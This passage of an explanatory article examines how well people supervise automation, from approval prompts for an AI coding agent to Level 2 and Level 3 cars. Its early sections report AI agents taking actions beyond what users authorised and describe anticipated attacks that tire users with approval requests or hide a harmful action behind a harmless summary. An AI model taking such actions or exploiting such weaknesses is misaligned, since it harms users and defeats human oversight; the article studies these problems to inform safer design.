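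Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the experiment cannot show whether about one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or whether every tester reads about one prompt in seven. A company could address the first problem by choosing its reviewers better, but that would not help with the second.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent also needs some caution. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the prompt appeared after a set time, for example, testers who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts before it. Some of the drop would then reflect the difference between quick and slow clickers rather than a change in anyone's attention.

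Evidence from real work is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions in which people approved actions by hand and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated checker. This comparison also has weaknesses. Users chose which mode to work in and may have used the two modes for different kinds of task, and a language model graded the harm.

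The testers' result is still useful. A catch rate of 13.6 per cent is so low that careful users could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them. But the experiment compared the checker with people clicking through prompts, not with people who had agreed to examine each one. Anthropic had earlier called the checker "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. In that earlier test, the checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

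### Three per cent and 39 per cent

Outside the experiment, users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93 per cent. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, although it concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The refusal rate doesn't measure the catch rate, which is the share of bad requests that a user refuses. Suppose 30 requests in 1,000 are bad. A user who refuses exactly those 30 and a user who refuses 30 at random both have a refusal rate of 3 per cent, but the first has a catch rate of 100 per cent and the second has a catch rate of about 3 per cent.

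Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests. Anthropic concludes that people look at plans more closely, which may well be true. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans give the user some of the richest information of any approval request, while most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Plans also come at the start, when the user is probably thinking about the task and hasn't yet moved on.

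But a plan has many steps, and one bad step is enough reason to reject it. If a user objects to 3 per cent of individual steps, and the objections are independent, they would find nothing wrong in about 61 per cent of 16-step plans (0.97^16). They would reject the other 39 per cent without checking each step any more carefully than when approving steps one at a time. Real plans vary in length, and nobody has shown that users behave this way. Users also reject plans because they prefer another approach, whether or not they see any danger.

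Some users check less because they have set the agent to ask less often. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had created a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let it run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

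In 31 reports, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. Even a user who read the prompt slowly would have to open the file to know what it does, and there is little time for that when an agent asks for approval hundreds of times a day.

Fewer refusals can also mean that people are checking in another way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users both auto-approve actions and interrupt the agent more often. They appear to have moved from confirming each action to supervising the agent as it works. This may suit an experienced programmer who can undo a mistake, but it is a poor substitute for confirmation when the first wrong action can't be reversed.

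### When people refuse more often

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) obtained much better results from people with less technical knowledge. The 113 participants had no professional background in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions involving things like emails, purchases, files and private data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

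One group approved or refused every action. A language model reviewed the actions for the second group. The third group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The third group blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that answered every prompt. Its members had chosen "ask" in 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but fewer prompts didn't make these participants more likely to refuse.

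Since each member of the third group had four rules, the group must have had 35 members, who together faced 245 unrequested actions. They blocked 40 per cent of these actions. The group that reviewed every action must therefore have blocked about 60 per cent, and the language model about 54 per cent. Both figures are far from 13.6 per cent, and people did about as well as the automated review.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts and had reason to refuse more than a third of the actions. They had also just practised judging examples from each category. Anthropic's testers had no practice and saw one bad command in a long run of good ones. Unrequested actions also aren't always harmful, and some of Yan's participants may have approved one because they liked it.

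The two experiments suggest that there is no single figure for how well people check. The catch rate probably depends on how often the product asks, how often the proposal is bad, and whether the prompt explains what will happen. Bad proposals are rare in most products, because a robot that proposed an unsafe crossing seven times out of 18 would never reach the market, and this rarity probably makes people less likely to catch them.

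### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it. After enough harmless prompts, they recognise the shape of the box and click before reading the words. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research that found this effect with security dialogues, and studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them.

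Habituation could explain the drop from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers, but so could tiredness or a sensible guess that the next prompt will be harmless. Somebody who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect another, and if reading each one takes effort, it's natural to read less. However, the harm from a rare exception may outweigh all the effort saved.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle an agent's requests for approval. How closely they checked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time they had and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from a tired user's approvals would ask less and less often about actions the user had stopped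 checking.

People may not do what they tell an interviewer they do. Salerno and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking study of developers reviewing code labelled as written by a language model. The developers' reviews differed from how they had said they would review. A company that asks its operators whether they check each crossing should expect a similar mismatch between their answers and their behaviour.

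Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion instead of searching for evidence oneself. Unlike a habituated user, who may not read the question at all, a user affected by automation bias may read it carefully but reason that the machine would not have proposed a dangerous action. Olson describes a study of a flight-planning aid whose suggestions sometimes failed to account for where bad weather was heading. Pilots often followed the risky suggestions anyway. Habituation is an unlikely explanation, because the pilots were not clicking through a long series of prompts.

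The reasoning behind automation bias is often sound. If a robot is right about 999 crossings in 1,000, its proposal to cross is strong evidence that the road is clear. But if the operator says yes only because the robot rated the crossing as safe, the product counts the robot's judgement twice.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind expects attacks that wear users out with approval requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. The second kind would work even on a user who reads the summary carefully, if they read nothing else.

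### From the cockpit and the keyboard to the kerb

People tend to miss an unexpected extra action because they check for what they expect, so the same should happen at street crossings. An operator who approves "cross now" will probably look for traffic on the road in front of the robot. If the robot has planned to cross a side road immediately afterwards, the operator may never look at it. The same applies to a driver who confirms a lane change without realising that the car will cross two lanes.

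Time pressure should also affect people's answers at a kerb, where it may be worse. A pilot can sometimes ask a controller to wait, and a permission prompt on a computer can stay open for hours, but a gap in traffic closes within seconds. A person who knows this has a reason to answer before looking both ways.

How much people habituate to prompts depends on who is answering them. Like Anthropic's testers, a remote operator who approves crossings for a whole fleet answers a long series of similar questions with someone else's property at stake. A blind traveller who crosses eight roads a day would take about six days to receive 50 prompts, with other activities and sleep in between. The experiment measured a decline within a single session, so it can't show whether attention recovers overnight. The traveller also has a very strong reason to check, because their own safety is at stake.

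The 13.6 per cent figure should not carry over to operators watching a road. Many dangerous commands are hard to recognise without technical knowledge, but almost any sighted adult can see that a lorry is coming. An operator with a clear picture of the road might catch far more than one danger in seven. But a road can look safe when it isn't, and the operator may then miss the danger, just as the pilots missed the error after opening the right page.

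How often people and machines make the same mistakes will also vary. An operator who sees only through the robot's cameras could share more mistakes with the robot than the testers did with the checker. A blind traveller who listens to the traffic should share fewer with the machine, except at a junction too noisy to hear an approaching engine.

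## Why do people come to rely too much on a machine that usually works?

Software testers at least see a permission prompt, even if they approve it out of habit. The driver of a Level 2 car usually gets no prompt and has to notice that the car is about to go wrong, after it has steered and kept its distance for hours. Psychologists knew that people do this badly long before cars could steer themselves.

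### The work that automation leaves over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Engineers tended to see the human operator as unreliable and to automate whatever they could. That left the operator to do the jobs nobody knew how to automate and to watch the computer in case it failed.

Experiments going back to 1950 found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. A classic way to make operators pay attention was to have them log readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

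Operators' skills fade while the machine does the work, which makes it harder for them to take over. A practised operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and cannot tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own handling. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

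Operators who have to take over may also not know the state of the plant. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who must act suddenly can't prepare this way, and a driver may have only seconds.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the supervisor's job. A company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The person cannot follow the computer's calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". This is less of a problem for drivers, who can see a barrier ahead without repeating the car's calculations, but they still have to guess whether the car will brake for it.

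Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A power company can buy a simulator to train its operators, but car buyers usually get only a manual. She also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills. Most of today's drivers likewise learned in cars they had to steer themselves.

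### Misuse and disuse

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant whose operators went back to manual control at night unless managers were on site. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used the term "disuse" for this kind of rejection, in which people neglect automation or use it too little. They distinguished it from "misuse", which is relying on automation so much that people may monitor it badly or make biased decisions. They also wrote of "abuse", when designers and managers automate a job without considering how well people will perform what is left of it.

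False alarms are a common cause of disuse. They often arise because designers forget how rare the danger is when they set an alarm's sensitivity. Suppose a car checks for obstacles at 100,000 points along its route, and 10 of those points have one. If it detects 99 per cent of the real obstacles and wrongly brakes at 1 in 1,000 of the other points, it will brake about 10 times for real obstacles and about 100 times by mistake. About ten out of eleven of its sudden stops will be mistakes, even though it judges 99.9 per cent of the points correctly.

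*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* draws on interviews with Tesla owners, one of whom described the car dropping from about 130 to 65 km/h almost instantly on a motorway in perfect weather. Owners call this phantom braking. The driver did not use the system for the next month or so. Whether this was disuse or good sense depends on how likely the car was to brake like that again.

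The evidence for disuse is clearer with simple warnings. *Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller's overview for IIHS, cites a 2023 check of more than 2,000 vehicles at American dealerships. Automatic emergency braking was on in 93 per cent of them. Among the vehicles that could warn of lane drift but not correct it, only 57 per cent had the warning on, although such warnings have reduced several kinds of police-reported crashes.

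A designer who reduces a system's warnings so that people will keep using it may lead them to rely on it too much, because drivers have little reason to watch a car that rarely warns them or makes a visible mistake.

### What steady reliability does to attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. Each flew four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch them.

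For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those with the variable one. Some of the constant routines performed poorly, so a machine evidently doesn't have to be excellent for people to stop checking it. They may stop because its steady performance gives them no new reason to check.

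In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor. They detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. This seems to contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, although the sessions lasted only half an hour and laboratory experiments need far more failures than a good machine produces. Parasuraman and colleagues had shown that people neglect a reliable machine when something else competes for their attention, and a bored driver in a car that steers itself can easily find a distraction.

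The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Researchers at the carmaker Volvo tested whether making drivers look at the road would be enough to prevent overreliance. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. The participant's car drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes behind another vehicle, mostly at 70 km/h. The vehicle in front then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag, about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it. Drivers could also have seen the obstacle briefly about 11 seconds earlier, while coming round a bend.

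| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation and reminders | What happened at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | A short instruction to supervise, with no reminders | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual, and reminders to look at the road | The car did not brake; 5 drivers hit the bag |
| 3 | 60 | A half-hour course, and reminders to look at the road; half also had to hold the wheel | The car did not brake; 16 drivers hit the bag or the inflatable car |

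In the first experiment, more than a third of drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once. One stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. The reminders in the second experiment stopped these long glances.

They did not prevent crashes. Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. During the course, drivers in the third experiment had been told that the car did not detect objects on the road, and had watched a video of what to do. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not reduce crashes either. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, seven of them with their hands on it, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. The groups were too small to draw any conclusion from the difference between nine and seven.

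Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they realised too late that they needed to act. One driver in the second experiment was about to steer but held back, thinking the car would go round the bag. On a seven-point scale, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. But they gave these ratings afterwards, when some may have been looking for a way to explain the crash.

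The 28 per cent figure would probably not apply on public roads. Two test leaders sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and a Volvo employee might reasonably assume that Volvo would not let them have a serious accident, as some participants said. None of the experiments included a group driving by hand, so it is unknown how many people would have hit a rubbish bag without the automation. But the crashes are hard to explain by drivers looking the wrong way.

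In the 2026 simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began to respond significantly later to three hazards and came closer to a collision when the car was steering than when they drove by hand. Most drivers anticipated the hazards when driving by hand. There was little sign that automation made them look at hazards later, and the researchers warn that the one significant delay in looking could be due to chance. A camera that checks the driver's eyes will not detect that a driver is waiting to see whether the car will brake.

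### A month with a Volvo

Experiments on tracks and in simulators last about an hour. To study drivers over weeks, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent Volvo S90s to volunteers in the Boston area and filmed them driving. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers using the system seemed disengaged more than twice as often after a month as they had at first.

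That result came from only ten people. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to 29 drivers in three groups, who had the cars at different times as Volvo updated the software. The table gives the percentage of motorway driving time they spent on tasks such as eating, grooming, handling a phone or using the car's controls.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
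|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

Groups A and B were cautious at first, then were distracted more than three times as much under Pilot Assist in the second fortnight. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. Group A's hands-off time under Pilot Assist rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent, while group B almost never took its hands off the wheel.

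IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) says that all three groups did such tasks more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, this is true only of the second fortnight. When the figures are weighted by hours, both groups spent about 11 per cent of their Pilot Assist time on these tasks over the whole month, slightly less than when driving by hand. Group B's figure of 24.7 per cent comes from only about 36 minutes of driving. The rise over time is therefore evidence that drivers relaxed, but not a precise measure of how much.

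Drivers also chose when to switch on Pilot Assist. Some may have done so because they wanted to eat a sandwich, so the automation may not have caused all of the distraction that accompanied it. Reagan and colleagues recruited group C from people who drove more on motorways and gave them training that emphasised the system's benefits, so the group's high figures may have as much to do with those drivers as with the updated software.

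### Learning the timing of a reminder

A second group from IIHS and MIT studied 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month and had never used partial automation before. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it showed a grey icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, it added sounds, and eventually slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

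The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 of these warnings, or about one every 3 miles. They usually nudged the wheel within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12 of them for one driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent and the rate of escalations fell by 64 per cent. Around the warnings, drivers were looking away from the road more, doing more things other than driving and taking both hands off the wheel more often. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) explains that they had learned how long they could do something else before the warnings became unpleasant. A manufacturer looking only at escalations might wrongly conclude that its drivers had become more attentive.

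The nudge had become something drivers could do without taking in what was in front of them, like the operator's log in Bainbridge's control room. It was also a poor test of attention because it produced false alarms. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, and such false alarms teach people to treat a warning as a nuisance.

Mueller and colleagues also draw the hopeful conclusion that drivers who can learn a bad habit from a system this quickly could learn a good one from it too. For that to happen, the system must be designed to detect something closer to attention than a small movement of the steering wheel.

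### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Drivers who relax a little might still be safer overall if the car prevents enough of their mistakes. Insurance claims are one way to check this. IIHS (2024) describes how its partner organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied BMW and Nissan models with and without various features.

For Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8 per cent lower if the car had collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Adding Nissan's partial automation brought no further reduction. In BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, the warning and braking features were associated with a 13 per cent reduction, and adaptive cruise control with a 25 per cent reduction. Partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

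Insurers' data do not show whether a system was on at the time of the crash, and they include many low-speed collisions that partial automation was never meant to prevent. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked at police records from 17 states and counted only the types of crash that partial automation might prevent.

Rogues with partial automation had 62 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while those with only warning and braking had 49 per cent fewer. But the advantage of partial automation was as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use it, as on fast ones. The advantage was greatest in the dark, and Cicchino found that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights, which may explain part of the difference.

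The cars in these studies are old, and newer systems may do better, but Mueller writes in the December 2026 version of her overview that it is still unknown whether partial automation improves safety. When claims data show no overall effect, the systems may do little either way, or they may prevent some crashes by keeping cars in their lanes while inattentive drivers cause about as many others, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

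### Tempe and Key Largo

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself under the supervision of a safety driver. According to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, the driver was watching television on her phone.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian about to cross its path. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was in control. The driver looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. In its final report, the US safety board blamed the driver's failure to watch the road, but also Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to guard against their complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from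 two to one. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the company's oversight and overall safety culture among the issues investigators examined.

Uber had given the driver a job of the kind Bainbridge called one of the worst, "very boring but very responsible". A more conscientious driver might well have stopped in time, but a company that hires enough people to do such a job should expect some of them to look at their phones.

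Private owners do the same job without pay or supervision. NHTSA, the US regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA found that foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked.

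These figures show that drivers missed hazards they could have seen, but not how often this happens per kilometre or whether the same people would have crashed without Autopilot. The problem has continued. Mueller cites five NTSB reports, dated 2017 to 2026, on fatal crashes in which misuse of partial automation played a role.

One such crash led to a large verdict against Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

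Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, because pressing the accelerator overrode the car's control of its speed. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

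This case of over-reliance is unusual because McGee was pressing the accelerator. He had taken over one part of the driving, probably without meaning to, while the car continued to steer. He said he had expected the system to help him if he made a mistake. A driver can know that a car has limits without knowing which of its functions are working at a given moment.

A jury decides who should pay, so its percentages do not measure how much of a crash the automation caused. But they do show that a jury can hold both the driver and the manufacturer responsible. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that blame should take account of what a supervising driver is able to do. Long periods of supervision make it harder to respond to a sudden failure, and the driver may not have time to regain a sense of the situation.

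### When is trust reasonable?

Watching a very reliable machine as closely as a bad one wastes effort, so some loss of attention is sensible. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and its wary driver misses 1 in 100, which leaves one uncorrected mistake every 100,000 km. An improved model makes a dangerous mistake only every 10,000 km. If its driver misses 1 in 20, one goes uncorrected every 200,000 km, so the driver is safer despite paying less attention. But if the driver misses 1 in 4, which is close to the share who hit the obstacle on Volvo's track, one goes uncorrected every 40,000 km, and the improved car is more dangerous than the original.

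Reliance on a good machine becomes over-reliance when the user's attention falls faster than the machine's failure rate. Drivers have almost no way of noticing when this happens. If failures occur at random and at a steady rate, a driver who has covered *n* kilometres without one can be 95 per cent confident only that there are no more than about 3 failures per *n* kilometres. The drivers on Volvo's track had covered about 35 km, enough to rule out, at that confidence level, a failure rate worse than about one every 12 km. Several nevertheless trusted the car almost completely, and one explained that it had made no errors so far.

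A longer record doesn't help an individual driver much. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish figure of one crash with severe or fatal injuries for every 39.1 million km driven. A driver would need to go about 117 million km without such a crash to be equally confident, from experience alone, that a car causes them no more often than that. A manufacturer with a large fleet could collect that much evidence but a single driver couldn't, so drivers would have to base their trust on published results. The independent results for partial automation are inconclusive.

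Better evidence suggests that drivers can learn a system's limits. Nearly three-quarters of the drivers on Volvo's track avoided the obstacle when the car did not brake, and Tesla's new users worked out the timing of its reminders within weeks. But the Tesla users got a reminder about every 5 km and could see at once what happened if they ignored it. A driver may encounter an obstacle that the car fails to brake for only once in years of use. In Volvo's second experiment, the researchers tried to show drivers early on that the car could fail. It drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before it reached the rubbish bag, but 5 of the 16 drivers still hit the bag.

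## How quickly and how well can a person take over?

The drivers on Volvo's test track got no request to take over and had to realise for themselves that the car would not brake. A Level 3 car does issue one, because its driver may be reading or watching a film when the car reaches a situation it can't handle. The driver then has a few seconds to take control.

### From the alert to steady control

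Suppose the driver is holding a phone when the alert sounds. To take over, the driver has to

1. notice the alert,
2. look up at the road,
3. understand the scene, including any traffic behind and alongside,
4. decide whether to brake, steer or simply carry on,
5. put down the phone and move hands and feet to the controls,
6. brake or steer, and
7. get back to steady control of speed and lane position.

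These steps overlap, and people often reach for the wheel before they understand the scene. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that the time drivers take to get physically ready varies little between situations. Grabbing the wheel seems to be largely a reflex, so it is weak evidence that the driver is ready to drive. On Volvo's track, seven drivers hit the obstacle with their hands already on the wheel.

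Most researchers therefore measure takeover time up to step 6, the first deliberate input. They commonly count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the wheel 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. But takeover time doesn't measure whether the input was safe. The driver may have braked when steering was safer, or steered into a lane without checking it. Takeover time also leaves out step 7, which can take much longer than the rest.

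### Five seconds' warning or seven

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared two warning times in a BMW simulator. They told 32 BMW employees that the automation was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless they heard an alert to take over. The car drove at 120 km/h for about 14 minutes while they did a visual task on a screen. Then the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the alert sounded. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had 7. A separate group drove the same route by hand, without an alert.

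Drivers given 5 seconds to take over began to brake after 2.06 seconds on average, and those given 7 seconds began after 3.10. They began to steer after an average of 2.27 and 3.65 seconds, respectively. The first input of either kind came after an average of 2.10 and 2.89 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues, so drivers with two extra seconds reacted about 0.8 seconds later but still had about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

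Both groups drove roughly. Their peak acceleration, including braking and swerving, averaged 6.8 metres per second squared with 5 seconds' warning and 5.7 with 7. The manual drivers averaged 2.9 and 1.8 in the matching conditions. Few of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. This caused no collisions because the experimenters had left the middle lane empty, but on a real motorway there might have been a car in the blind spot.

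Gold and colleagues concluded that a shorter warning produces faster but generally worse reactions. Their evidence for this is weaker than for their finding that automation makes the manoeuvre harsher, because the difference in acceleration between the 5- and 7-second warning groups was not statistically significant. The groups were small, with 15 and 13 drivers left after exclusions, and there were only 13 manual drivers in total for comparison.

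### Forty seconds to settle

While the BMW experiment tested takeover in an emergency, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied what happens after an ordinary handover on a simulated motorway, with no obstacle to avoid. They analysed the driving of 37 experienced drivers at about 110 km/h. On one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds or more. Drivers then had to steer for a minute before it came back on.

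In both cases, drivers took about 10 seconds to resume control. They made very few steering corrections in that time, then exaggerated ones for another 10 to 15 seconds, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. At that speed, a car covers more than a kilometre in 40 seconds.

The car's position in its lane varied least during the first 10 seconds, presumably because the car was still following the path the automation had set. Measuring only those 10 seconds would therefore make the takeover look better than it was.

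Drivers looked at the road more steadily when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away. Merat and colleagues suggest that expecting a handover helps. However, the second system was designed to hand over control when drivers were not looking at the road, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of surprise from that of distraction. The 40-second figure is the time drivers needed for their steering to settle, and they can brake for a wreck before then.

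### When there is no hurry

Many takeovers will be routine, such as when a car is about to leave the motorway. For *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers in a simulator either monitor the car or read a newspaper, then asked them to take control without time pressure. Reading made them slower and their times more varied. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and the researchers urged designers to plan for this range instead of the average.

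The slowest drivers weren't necessarily incapable of going faster. In a related experiment, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, told participants to comply only when they felt it was safe. They compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 who used Tesla's Autopilot on British motorways:

| | Median | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 4.56 seconds | 1.97 | 25.75 |
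| Motorway | 3.08 seconds | 1.21 | 15.41 |

The number of simulator drivers and their slowest time match those in the other 2017 experiment, so the two probably share data and should not count as independent confirmation.

The motorway drivers were about a second and a half faster than the simulator drivers, but they had extra training and a safety driver beside them. They could also take over by braking, steering or pushing a stalk, whereas the simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen. Both groups were asked to hand over or resume control every 30 to 45 seconds, which is far more practice than an owner would get. Even so, one motorway driver took 15 seconds to take over.

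### What makes a takeover slower or faster

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants to compare takeover times across conditions. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to estimate the effect of each condition with the others held constant. Its baseline is a Level 3 driver doing a visual task without holding anything, who hears an alert in an urgent situation with no other traffic to consider. Each other row changes one condition:

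| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| Device in the hand | 2.71 |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 |
| Low urgency | 3.43 |
| No visual task | 1.95 |
| Alert without sound | 2.66 |
| Alert with added vibration | 1.80 |

The model uses the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. Holding a device adds 26 per cent and the presence of other road users adds 20 per cent. Together they raise takeover time from the baseline of 2.15 seconds to about 3.25 seconds (2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20).

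A phone delays takeover partly because the driver has to move it out of the way. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to perceive and process the alert. They recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover request could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

Practice had a large effect. In studies that compared drivers' first and second takeovers, drivers were about one second faster the second time. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people repeatedly, so an owner who gets a takeover request for the first time in months would probably take longer than the overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Age made no consistent difference, although older people react more slowly in simple tests. They may compensate by being more cautious and taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

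The effect of urgency is the hardest to interpret. People take over faster when they must, but when they have more time they first check the mirrors or adjust their seat. A manufacturer that reports very short takeover times may therefore simply be giving people very little warning.

### How much warning is enough

A warning has to come early enough for the driver to take over and then complete the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues call the time left for the manoeuvre the takeover buffer. They calculated it for a set of experiments by subtracting drivers' response times from the warning times the researchers had recommended, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. The average takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds.

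This is a rough guide, since each experiment tested only a few warning times and the researchers applied different standards. One group, for example, wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, and considered 10 seconds acceptable. Even so, the results suggest that a designer who allows only for the takeover time gives the driver less than half the warning they need.

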